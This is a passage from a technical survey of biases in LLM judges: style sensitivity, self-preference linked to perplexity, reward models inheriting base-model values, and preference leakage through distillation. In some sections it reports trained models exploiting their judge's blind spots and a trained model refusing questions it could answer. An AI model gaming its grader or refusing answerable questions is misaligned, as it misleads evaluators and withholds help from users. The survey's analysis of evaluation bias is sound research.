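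Tone affects scores as well. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took research ideas from 600 machine-learning conference papers and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite each in several styles, including a verbose one, an overconfident one and one with a grand vision of the idea's importance. In other versions DeepSeek-V3 changed the substance, for example by introducing a logical flaw. Judges scored every version on novelty, feasibility, significance, rigor and clarity. The resulting benchmark, SciStyleBench, measures sensitivity to a style $p$ with a Style Bias Index:

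$$\text{SBI}(p)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|(J_p-J_{\text{plain}})-(J_{\text{para}}-J_{\text{plain}})\big|$$

Here $J_p$ is the score of the styled version, $J_{\text{plain}}$ is the score of a version without rhetoric, and $J_{\text{para}}$ is the score of a simple paraphrase. The plain score cancels, so the index is the average absolute difference between the scores of the styled version and the paraphrase. It averaged 0.566 points across four general-purpose judges.

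Some of that movement is deserved. The index for clarity was 1.185, higher than for any other criterion, and a verbose rewrite really can be less clear. If that figure covers the same runs as the overall average, the other four criteria average about 0.41. Random variation in scoring also raises an index built from absolute differences. And the rewriting wasn't perfect. Human annotators thought about 93% of the sampled rewrites preserved the scientific substance and about 90% kept the same quality. (The text and the table give slightly different percentages, for 320 and 240 pairs.)

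The index also needs a second measure, because a judge that gives everything the same score gets a perfect zero. OpenReviewer, a Llama model fine-tuned to review papers, came close to doing this in one setting, where its index was 0.078 but it never scored the stronger of two versions higher when the substance differed.

Even so, the style effects could change which ideas a judge selects. When Ji and colleagues ranked all 600 ideas, restyling them replaced 4.6% of the top five on average and 15.9% of the top thirty. DeepSeek-V3 wrote every version, just as Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both versions in each markdown pair. Using a single model as the writer helps isolate presentation, but it doesn't show whether judges prefer their own way of writing.

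### Perplexity and familiarity

Listing every stylistic feature that a judge might share with the model it is grading would be impractical. The likelihood that the judge assigns to an answer can serve as a single measure of shared style, since a model should find text in its own style easy to predict. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) proposes that this familiarity causes self-preference.

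In one of their examples, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings and then gave a list, while GPT-3.5 Turbo went straight to the list. The human annotator and GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as a judge, both preferred the direct answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither answer contains an obvious mistake, so the choice depends on whether the evaluator prefers an answer with the opening explanation.

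Their measure of familiarity is perplexity, or $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the judge-side likelihood defined in the first section.

If a judge assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to the four tokens of an answer, the average log-probability is −1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8. This means the judge was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. If a rarer synonym with probability 0.01 replaces the second token and the other probabilities stay the same, the average falls to −1.84 and the perplexity more than doubles to 6.3. The same substitution in a 400-token answer would barely change the perplexity.

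Wataoka and colleagues used pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. They used six open models as judges, computed each judge's perplexity on both answers in a pair, and grouped the pairs by the difference. Within each group, they compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first answer. Most judges favored the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than the humans. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges showed a similar preference whether or not they had written one of the answers.

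The style-matching explanation is that an LLM judge gives higher scores to text it can predict easily. Its own text is the easiest for it to predict, so it would favor its own answers even without recognizing them.

GPT-4, the model with the clearest bias, is missing from this analysis because Wataoka and colleagues couldn't obtain its perplexities. It agreed with the human vote in 94.5% of cases where the human preferred GPT-4's answer, and in 42.5% of cases where the human preferred the other one. This 52-point gap was the largest of the eight models tested. Some of it is probably noise in the votes, because when a strong model loses a single human vote, that vote is more likely than usual to be a mistake. The team later added several Llama models, which also responded to perplexity more than people did, but there were no human votes on answers that those models had written.

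The comparison with human voters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge can favor predictable (low-perplexity) answers more than humans do just by being more accurate. Suppose the more predictable answer really is better in 80% of some group of pairs. A human voter who identifies the better answer 70% of the time will choose the predictable one in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases, while a judge that is right 90% of the time will choose it in 74%. This explanation is hard to believe for Vicuna-7b, a small model from 2023, but it is a serious possibility for newer judges.

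Judges can also share a preference for low-perplexity text. If a plainly worded answer is easy for all models to predict and they all score it higher, the model that wrote it gains with every judge, just as it does with markdown. A judge's self-preference requires text that is easier for that judge to predict than for other judges.

### What the 61% fall means

With the crossed panel from the previous section, we can isolate this judge-specific part. Awuni and colleagues reported average log-probabilities of −0.69 for the judge's own family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4. They calculated these averages from the first 400 characters of each answer.

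Each family's answers count as related text for one judge and unrelated text for the other three, and each judge has one related family and three unrelated ones. So the likelihood gap between related and unrelated text can't come from one family writing more predictable answers or from one judge being more confident about everything. It is an interaction between judge and family, like the family lift in scores.

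The regression mentioned in the first section predicts a judge's support for an answer from whether the judge and the model that wrote the answer share a family, controlling for overall ability, style similarity, length and the identity of the families. The odds of support were about 35% higher when the two models shared a family (a coefficient of 0.299). This fell to about 12% (0.116) after adding the likelihood advantage, which is the judge's average log-probability for the answer minus that for the opposing answer. An increase of one standard deviation in likelihood advantage raised the odds by about 15%.

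Likelihood was nearly as good a predictor for unrelated text as for related text. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' finding that perplexity matters regardless of who wrote the answer.

The 61% fall in the family coefficient doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of family preference. Suppose that a family's models have all learned the same layout, which appears in 80% of related answers and 20% of unrelated ones. The judge adds 10 points for the layout and nothing for predictability, so related answers score 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points higher on average. Answers with the layout also happen to be easy for the judge to predict, and answers without it are hard. A regression that controls for likelihood will then attribute all 6 points to likelihood, and the family coefficient will drop to zero, even though making an answer more predictable without changing its layout wouldn't change its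 score.

In the real panel, the common cause could be layout, a habit of hedging, or an opinion that the family's models share.

Awuni and colleagues also give a more technical reason. In a logistic regression, adding a predictor can change the other coefficients even when it is unrelated to them. For example, a judge might see two equally common kinds of comparison. Without a family link, it supports the answer 20% of the time in one kind and 80% in the other. A family link adds 1 to the log-odds in both, which raises the rates to 40% and 92%. Averaged over both kinds, support rises from 50% to 66%, which corresponds to a coefficient of only 0.66. Adding the kind of comparison to the regression brings the family coefficient back up to 1, even though the kind of comparison is unrelated to family.

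Here the added predictor raises the coefficient, whereas in the panel the coefficient fell. The distortion is probably slight, since the likelihood effect in the panel is also modest, but the common cause is a more serious problem.

The 61% could also be too low. The first 400 characters are an imperfect measure of how familiar a whole answer is, and a regression tends to underestimate the effect of a predictor measured with error. Some of the remaining 0.116 could be due to familiarity that this measure missed.

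Awuni and colleagues tried a more direct measure of style, the similarity of text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts similar in content and style get similar numbers. The measure had no significant predictive power (p = 0.91), but this is weak evidence against style matching because sentence embeddings mostly capture meaning, and all the answers to a question are about the same thing. Awuni and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't register individual features such as lists, markdown structure and hedging, which a judge is most likely to match.

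### Predictable text may be better text

Developers train models on text they consider good, so a well-trained model should assign low probability to a garbled or confused answer. Wataoka and colleagues similarly suggest that a text may be hard for a judge to predict because it comes from a domain the judge handles poorly. If so, a preference for low perplexity is partly a preference for coherent answers, and a judge without it would be worse.

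This objection is serious for the analysis of Chatbot Arena but weaker for the panel, because an answer's quality doesn't change with the judge. If Yi's answers were predictable only because they were good, they should have been about as predictable to Llama's judge as to Yi's. General quality can't explain why an answer's likelihood depends on which judge is paired with which model.

The objection could still hold in a narrower form, because Yi's judge may detect merits in Yi's answers that the others miss. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity may capture quality that a judge genuinely values, and their human check can't rule this out.

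Perplexity reflects content as well as wording. If a judge would answer 42 to a sum, it will assign a high probability to "42" and a low one to "44", however the surrounding sentence is phrased. An answer can therefore have low perplexity because it matches the judge's style or because it gives the same answer the judge would.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether perplexity fully explains another known preference of LLM judges, for answers in English. They used multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages and had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, often in different languages. The prompt told the judges to ignore the language. Most judges favored English answers when the question was in English.

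They then measured the perplexity of the answers under the judge M-Prometheus-14B. To keep unfamiliar phrasing from distorting the figure, they had GPT-4.1 fit each answer into the judge's usual way of responding and counted only the words that carried the answer. The judge preferred answers with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so perplexity accounted for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge favored an English answer more strongly over a Chinese answer than over another English one.

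So a preference can remain when perplexity is equal, but how much remains is less certain. Zhou and colleagues warn that noise in their perplexity figures may make the separate effect of language look too large. Perplexity per token is also hard to compare across languages, because models split some languages into many more tokens than others. The effect that perplexity did not explain was largest for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba. Some judges were close to guessing on Yoruba, and may have picked English because they could read it.

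The study provides little evidence about self-preference, since no judge wrote any of the answers and the measurement was designed to reduce differences in phrasing. It does suggest that perplexity doesn't fully capture what a judge finds familiar.

### Rewriting the answers

A more direct approach is to change the style of the answers and see whether self-preference falls. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the DBG score, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style, either "attractive" or humorous. They then compared the win rate each judge gave its own answers with the win rate those answers received from the gold judges other than DeepSeek-V3.

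One experiment compared the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had no assistant training. After the answers were rewritten in the same attractive style, the DBG score, a measure of self-preference, fell from 3.3% to 1.4% for the larger model and from 18.7% to 7.2% for the smaller one. These drops are what we would expect if self-preference depends on style.

But the rewriting may also have changed how good the answers were. A pretrained 8B model's answers often ramble or repeat themselves, and a strong model asked to make those answers attractive will probably fix this. Suppose the small model judges at random, giving itself a 50% win rate. If the gold judges gave its original answers a 31% win rate, its DBG score would be 19%. If rewriting improved the answers enough to raise that win rate to 43%, the score would drop to 7%, even though the small model had never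 preferred its own style.

Chen and colleagues report that the rewriting had little effect on the meaning of the answers. But two answers can have the same meaning and differ in how clear or convincing they are, so the rewriting may still have changed their relative quality. A better check would be whether the gold judges' win rates stayed the same after rewriting. If they did and the judge's own preference still fell, a change in relative quality would be an unlikely explanation.

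In a separate comparison, pretrained Llama-3.1-8B had a self-preference (DBG) score of 25.6%, against 0.2% for the version with assistant training. The high score may not show that self-preference can arise without the distinctive layout and phrasing that assistants learn in post-training, because pretrained models are poor at following a grading prompt and random judging would produce the same score.

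Smaller edits are less likely to change an answer's quality. Researchers had judges compare pairs of answers to reading-comprehension questions from the QuALITY test. Each answer was a multiple-choice option with a short reason, and exactly one answer in each pair was correct. When the researchers replaced just two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms, the judges chose their own wrong answers less often.

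A badly chosen synonym can make an answer worse, so the researchers also had each judge compare answers by two other models, before and after the same kind of edit. Those verdicts changed less. If the edits had mainly made the answers worse, an outside judge should have marked them down about as much as the model that wrote them did. People and OpenAI's o3 model also checked the edits and found little loss of quality.

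This is better evidence that something in the exact wording matters, but it doesn't establish that the reason is predictability. A model mostly writes words it finds likely, so almost any substitution makes the text less predictable to that model in particular. The same substitution may also make the text harder for the model to recognize as its own, which could also explain the result.

The researchers then had each judge paraphrase its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. If self-preference came only from wording, it should have disappeared. Instead, the judges chose their own wrong answers more often than before.

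One explanation is that once the wording is the same, the judge favors the conclusion it agrees with. It has already reached the wrong conclusion once and reaches it again, like the judge in the previous section that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia. If so, wording isn't the only thing that affects its scores. But the paraphrase may have changed quality here too. The judge was restating an argument for a conclusion it thought was wrong, and it could easily have left out a detail that made the argument convincing. One could test this by showing the paraphrases to other judges and checking whether they also find the correct answer less persuasive than the original.

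Another experiment tested wording against agreement by swapping the explanations, so that the judge's option came with the competitor's explanation and the competitor's option came with the judge's. The stronger models became more willing to choose the competitor's correct option when it came with their own explanation, but most verdicts didn't change. The swap can't isolate style either, because an explanation contains arguments as well as phrasing.

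### Varying predictability alone

Each of these edits changes several things at once, and the likelihood analysis is observational. Awuni and colleagues note that an experiment must vary predictability while holding quality fixed to show that familiarity causes the score shift.

With a single judge, it is difficult to separate the effect of predictability from that of writing quality. The easiest way to make a text less predictable is to use rarer words or more awkward sentences, which readers have good reason to dislike. Using two judges from different model families makes the test easier. A person or an unrelated model writes many versions of the same answer, with the same claims in the same order and about the same length and layout. Both judges then compute the likelihood of every version. The experimenter selects pairs in which judge A assigns a higher likelihood to version 1 and judge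 B to version 2, and has both judges score them.

Suppose judge A gives the two versions 7.4 and 7.0, while judge B gives them 7.1 and 7.3. The difference of differences is (7.4 − 7.0) − (7.1 − 7.3) = 0.6. If both judges gave version 1 an extra half point for being slightly better written, the result would still be 0.6. The versions therefore don't have to be equal in quality, as long as both judges reward the difference equally. Human readers could check separately that the claims are the same. Neither judge wrote any of the versions, so neither can be rewarding its own work.

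Even then, the words that make version 1 predictable to judge A might raise the score for some other reason. Using several kinds of edits would help, for example synonyms in one set, word order in another and punctuation in a third. If scores rise with likelihood by about the same amount in every set, predictability itself becomes the most plausible cause. If scores rise in only one set, the feature edited in that set is probably the cause, and likelihood is only correlated with it.

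The result would also give the share of the family lift that familiarity causes, which the regression can't. In the panel, the family gap in average log-probability was 0.69 and the family lift was 6.7 percentage points. If a gap of this size moved support by 4 points in an experiment with the same judges, familiarity would account for about 4 of the 6.7 points, assuming the causes' effects are additive. If support didn't change, the 61% fall would reflect a common cause.

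Another option is to change the judge instead of the text. One could briefly train a judge further on a random half of a set of answers and see whether their scores rise relative to the other half. The training makes those answers more predictable to the judge without changing their content or quality. It may also teach the judge other things about them, including their conclusions, so the test should use only answers whose conclusions the judge already accepts.

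## Reward-model inheritance

Reward-model inheritance traces a judge's style preferences, and some other models' tendency to match them, to the scores used in training. Style matching alone leaves both unexplained. Suppose a reward model gives extra points for bold text because the LLM it was built on or the annotators favored it. An assistant trained against this reward model learns to use bold. When a developer later prompts the assistant to grade answers, it scores bold ones higher. Another model trained against the same reward model or a similar one also writes in bold, so this judge gives it extra credit.

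All of these steps have to hold, and reward models also have to differ from each other, because a bonus that every judge gives equally creates no interaction.

### What a reward model takes from its base model

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing LLM, making it output a single score, and training it on preference pairs. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured how much the original LLM's value biases persist after this training in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*.

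Their method is to give the reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", score every token in the vocabulary as the reply, and rank the tokens by reward. Christian and colleagues had earlier used this method on two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one based on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

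To see if this pattern was general, the researchers tested ten leading open reward models, four based on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, and sorted the answers with word lists from psychology. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends"). For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked communion words lower. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that simply scored familiar words higher would do so for both questions. Words about loyalty, authority and sanctity didn't reverse, so those differences are harder to interpret as values.

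The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the ranks followed a bell curve, a random result from the higher group would beat one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. Even Llama-based models averaged more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33).

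Model size could explain part of this. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### Reading a reward out of probabilities

If the leanings come from the base models, they should be visible there too. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to 82 agency and communion nouns, and found the same pattern in both the pretrained and assistant versions. Assistant training therefore can't be its only source.

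They also compared the models through an implicit reward, which one can calculate without any reward model. Preference optimisation usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (the model before this training). The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

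$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two answers to the same question.

For example, suppose a model answers "Love" with probability 0.60 and "Freedom" with probability 0.10 before training, and 0.45 and 0.30 afterwards. With $\beta=0.5$, and leaving out the shared term, the reward for "Freedom" is 0.5 × log(0.30/0.10) = 0.55 and the reward for "Love" is 0.5 × log(0.45/0.60) = −0.14. Under the reward-model formula from the first section, this difference of 0.69 means "Freedom" would beat "Love" two times in three. "Freedom" has the higher reward because training made it more likely, even though the trained model still answers "Love" more often.

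This lets researchers infer an assistant's preferences using only its probabilities from before and after training, even if the developer never trained a separate reward model or never released it. The result is approximate because real training stops short of the ideal solution. If the "before" model is the pretrained one, the ratio also includes everything that instruction tuning changed.

The formula works for any two models, even if neither was derived from the other. Christian and colleagues asked what reward would turn Gemma 2 2B into Llama 3.2 3B. The plain log ratio can give high scores to tokens that both models would almost never produce. A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a log ratio of 9.2. The researchers therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" in the example above would then score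 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.22, and the unlikely token would score almost zero.

Of the 85,517 shared tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second to last. The marker that opens bold text ranked last, so the biggest difference on Gemma's side was formatting. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama models (1 to 70 billion parameters) with Gemma models (2 to 27 billion).

### How long the difference lasts

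Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from the small Llama and Gemma assistants, using identical data and settings. This largely removes the problem of model size. In training on about 77,000 preference pairs from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same.

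The researchers varied the amount of data by using between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The source of the data had little effect, but the gap between Llama and Gemma shrank as the amount grew. It took about 100,000 pairs to overcome it.

That number is unlikely to be a general threshold. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favored communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models from another team differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text. Christian and colleagues trained with low-rank adapters, which add a small set of new weights and leave the original ones fixed. Training all the weights might erase the difference sooner.

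So two developers could use the same preference data and still get reward models that disagree, which an interaction requires. It's less clear how much this matters for ordinary grading, since a preference for "Freedom" over "Love" will rarely decide which of two maths solutions a judge rates higher.

### Quirks a reward model could pass on

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) looked for preferences that affect full answers. An LLM proposed features that seemed common in high-scoring answers, and other LLMs made small edits to add or remove each feature. The researchers counted a feature as a bias if it raised the reward but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as a judge, preferred the version without it. They then tried variations on the most promising features.

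They applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. For questions about politics, putting three spaces between words raised the reward by 0.41 during the search, but Claude preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. For questions about made-up events, adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the reward-model formula, but Claude preferred those answers 16% of the time. Of 17 candidate biases, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and Claude on new prompts. The reward model also favored bold text across a broad mix of prompts, and lists when the user asked for a how-to guide.

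Annotators usually record one overall preference for each pair of answers, so a reward model can easily credit the wrong feature. An assistant trained on the reward model's scores might later fail to separate one criterion from another.

The search keeps only features that Claude scores lower, so it is good at finding disagreements between evaluators, but this also means that Claude, at least, has not inherited a preference for these features. If such preferences are inherited, an assistant trained against Skywork-V2-8B should penalize triple spacing less when it acts as a judge, but Wang and colleagues didn't train one. The author model would also have to produce triple spacing during training to learn that it raises the reward, because reinforcement learning rewards only answers that the model produces. Bold text and invented details are more likely to be learned this way because models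 already produce both.

### What the trained model absorbs

In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) measured which of a grader's preferences carry over to the model it trains. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". Many of the runs used an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward.

When a model answered a training question wrongly, the judge that had trained it was 34 percentage points more likely to accept the answer than other judges were. Like the column comparison in the second section, this holds the author fixed and varies the judge. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. The models had mostly memorised particular wrong answers that their judge rewarded, so an ordinary evaluation on unseen questions would show little of this effect.

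Preferences about form spread much further. When a grader rewarded long answers, the trained model wrote longer answers to new questions in all eight runs.

A model can also learn to refuse new questions of a kind for which the judge rejected most answers in training. Qwen3.5-9B, used as a judge with a strict cutoff, accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. It assigned a 96% probability to "Rome" being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected the answer because the cutoff was above 98%. It rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals, all of which it had answered correctly before.

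All judges share many of these doubts, so these would cancel in the interaction. On one dataset, 76% to 88% of the right answers that one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of the other three. But the trained models also picked up judge-specific doubts. Yue and Vance looked at right answers that one judge rejected and another accepted, and compared the models those two judges had trained. In 43 of 44 comparisons, the model trained by the rejecting judge refused more of them on new questions.

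The trained models didn't copy their judges exactly. When Llama named the correct capital, a judge based on OLMo-2-13B rejected the answer 84% of the time for former states and 46% for present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused to answer 89% of the time for former states and 5% for present-day ones. A moderate difference in the judge became an almost absolute one in Llama, so an author model may not match the preferences of the judge that trained it very well.

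In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge's preference can pass to the model it trains through scores when nothing in the text refers to that preference. They gave judges a favorite animal, by prompting or fine-tuning, and had them score lists of invented syllables or numbers. The reward was the likelihood the judge assigned to each list, much like the familiarity measure in the previous section. In 17 of 48 setups, the trained model's preference moved measurably toward its judge's animal.

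The effects were small. A shift of 0.035 on their scale means the probability ratio between two animal names differs by about 7% between models whose judges favored different animals. They detected no transfer when the judge came from another model family. If other hidden preferences behave like this, they would mainly pass between related models, whereas a preference for visible features such as length can also pass between unrelated ones.

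### From writing to judging

There seems to be no published test of whether an assistant trained against a reward model applies that reward model's preferences when it judges. The assistant uses the same weights for writing and judging, so some carry-over is plausible. But preference optimisation adjusts the answers the assistant writes, and may hardly change its verdicts on other models' answers.

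The refusals in Yue and Vance's experiment are a reason for doubt. When they prevented the trained Llama from saying "I don't know", it gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. Training had made the model less willing to answer but hadn't removed the knowledge. Such a model might refuse to name the capital of the Roman Empire but still accept "Rome" when grading someone else's answer.

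A researcher could use the implicit reward to test directly whether an assistant judges by what it learned during preference optimisation. Using the assistant and its checkpoint from just before that training, the researcher would calculate the implicit reward for pairs of answers written by unrelated models, then have both versions judge the pairs. If the assistant does judge by what it learned, it should favour the answers with the higher implicit reward more than the checkpoint does.

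### Judges that grade the models they trained

Some experiments skip this step by using an LLM judge to provide the reward and then to evaluate the model. They can show whether a model learns to score well with the particular judge that trained it, but a rising score from that judge isn't enough to show this. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that when models were trained with judges that score answers without first reasoning, their scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from a stronger judge fell.

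Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) came closest to a crossed test in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (not to be confused with Soumik's *Judging the Judges*). They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions with the same rubrics but different judges. GPT-4o-mini then graded the trained models' answers on HealthBench, and GLM-5.3-Flash, from an unrelated family, graded the same answers. The last column shows the difference.

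| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.54 | 28.47 | 5.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 | 30.80 | 3.09 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.95 | 29.00 | 1.95 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 | 28.45 | 1.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 | 33.15 | 0.66 |

GLM is a more severe grader than GPT-4o-mini for all the models. When GLM replaced GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the three models trained by judges from other companies lost 1.3 points on average. The model trained by GPT-4o-mini lost 1.8 points more than that average, and the one trained by GPT-4o lost 3.8 points more. Inheritance predicts these extra losses. Unexpectedly, the extra loss was larger for the model trained by GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o-mini was the original grader, so the GPT-4o family may share the relevant preferences.

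Answer length is an unlikely explanation. The model trained by DeepSeek wrote longer answers than the one trained by GPT-4o-mini and lost the least.

Leniency toward particular errors is more plausible. In related training runs, when GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek judge disagreed strongly, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating 99.6% of the time. One answer argued that doctors could justifiably override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, though the rubric required the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Inheritance could still occur this way, because a model can learn to skip whatever its judge overlooks in training, and the same judge will overlook it again in the evaluation.

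The comparison has only two evaluators, and GLM was not the training judge for any of the models. Each training judge was used to train only one model, so random variation between training runs could also account for part of a gap this size.

Two smaller checks of whether judges favor models they helped train gave different results. In *ActReview* (2026), GPT-5.4 helped train a model that writes peer reviews, then compared its reviews with those of three other systems. Claude, which had no role in the training, and human graders judged the same 200 cases. All three judges preferred the trained model overall, and GPT-5.4 did not systematically favor it more than the others did, although 200 cases are too few to rule out a bias of a few points. *Autorubric* (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash as both training judge and evaluator, then repeated the evaluation with GPT-5.4-mini. The trained model averaged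 0.795 with either judge, but GPT-5.4-mini scored the untrained model higher than Gemini had, so the improvement looked smaller. However, GPT-5.4-mini graded newly generated answers, and *Autorubric* acknowledges that the check can't isolate the effect of changing judges.

### The crossed reward-model test

The full chain is therefore an inference. There is good evidence that reward models keep some of their base model's preferences and that training passes some of a grader's preferences on to the model being trained, but we don't know whether the resulting assistants favor each other's answers.

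Testing for reward-model inheritance requires training copies of one model against different reward models and having each copy judge the others. The reward models could be built from Llama, Gemma and Qwen using the same preference data, and Christian and colleagues have released suitable ones. Every copy should start from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, so that synthetic training data from a related model doesn't make some copies more alike than others. The copies then answer the same new prompts and grade the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders and without model names.

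Here, the column lift is calculated by reward model instead of family. It measures how much more the judges trained against a reward model favour answers from models trained against the same one than the other judges do. Before preference optimisation, all the copies are identical, so any lift must be noise. If inheritance is real, a lift should appear and grow as training continues.

The experiment should use each reward model to train at least two copies of the same language model, with different random seeds. If one copy then judges the other's answers, self-recognition is a less likely explanation for high scores, though the two copies may write very similarly. The experiment can also compare different reward models. If the Gemma-based and Qwen-based reward models agree more with each other than with the Llama-based one, judges trained against Gemma's should favor answers from models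 trained against Qwen's over answers from models trained against Llama's.

A positive lift could still come from style, because models trained against the same reward will pick up the same habits. To test this, the experimenter can add a fixed bonus to one reward model for a harmless feature, such as ending with a one-line summary. Unrelated models then write answers with and without the summary, and the assistant trained against that reward model judges them. If the assistant now uses summaries itself but scores them no higher than its starting checkpoint did, the bonus affected only its writing. If it scores them higher, removing the summaries from the author models' answers should shrink the lift.

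Because the experimenter chooses the size of a planted bonus, an experiment that uses one can show that a preference can pass from a reward model to a judge's scores, but not how much this happens in practice. Estimating that requires ordinary reward models, and the differences between them may be small enough that the experiment needs many prompts and several training runs per reward model.

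## Training-data overlap

Two models can pick up the same habits by learning from the same text, even without a common reward model. They may share pretraining or post-training data, or one may have learned from answers that the other, or a related model, generated.

Shared pretraining text mainly passes on beliefs and errors. If a popular web page gives the wrong date for a battle, two models that learned from it may repeat the mistake, and each will then accept it from the other. However, developers' pretraining collections overlap heavily, and an error that every judge has learned cancels out when judges are compared, like any other shared bias. An interaction between judge and author model arises only if both learned from text that the other judges didn't.

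Shared post-training data involve far less text than shared pretraining data but more directly affect a model's phrasing and which answers it favors. Distillation can pass on phrasing, mistakes and preferences together. Any of these overlaps would probably also make the author model's text easier for the judge to predict, and this predictability may account for part of the higher scores.

### Preference leakage

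Researchers can distil a model on purpose, which makes this kind of overlap the easiest to study. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, describe a generator $G$ that writes synthetic training data, a student that learns from these data, and a judge $J$ that grades the student's answers $y$. Leakage occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}_J(y)\mid G\sim J\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[\text{score}_{J'}(y)\mid G\not\sim J'\big],$$

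where $\sim$ means "is related to" and $J'$ is an unrelated judge that assesses quality equally well. The extra credit must come from superficial features that the student learned from the generator, such as style, format or wording. Li and colleagues used pairwise comparison, so a related judge's general leniency can't explain the difference.

A generator and a judge count as related if they are the same model, if one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or if they belong to the same model family.

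In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, producing three student models that differed only in which model had written their training data. They did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. They started from the pretrained versions because the instruction-tuned versions might already have learned from another model's outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared the students' answers to two sets of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard (500 questions) and AlpacaEval 2.0 (805).

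Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of generator $i$, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of $W_{ii}$ and $W_{ij}$, the win rates that this student gets from the two judges. The preference leakage score is

$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac12\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right).$$

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2%, while GPT-4o gave that student 44.9%. Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average, 54.05%. The overall score is the mean of the two percentage differences, 18.4%.

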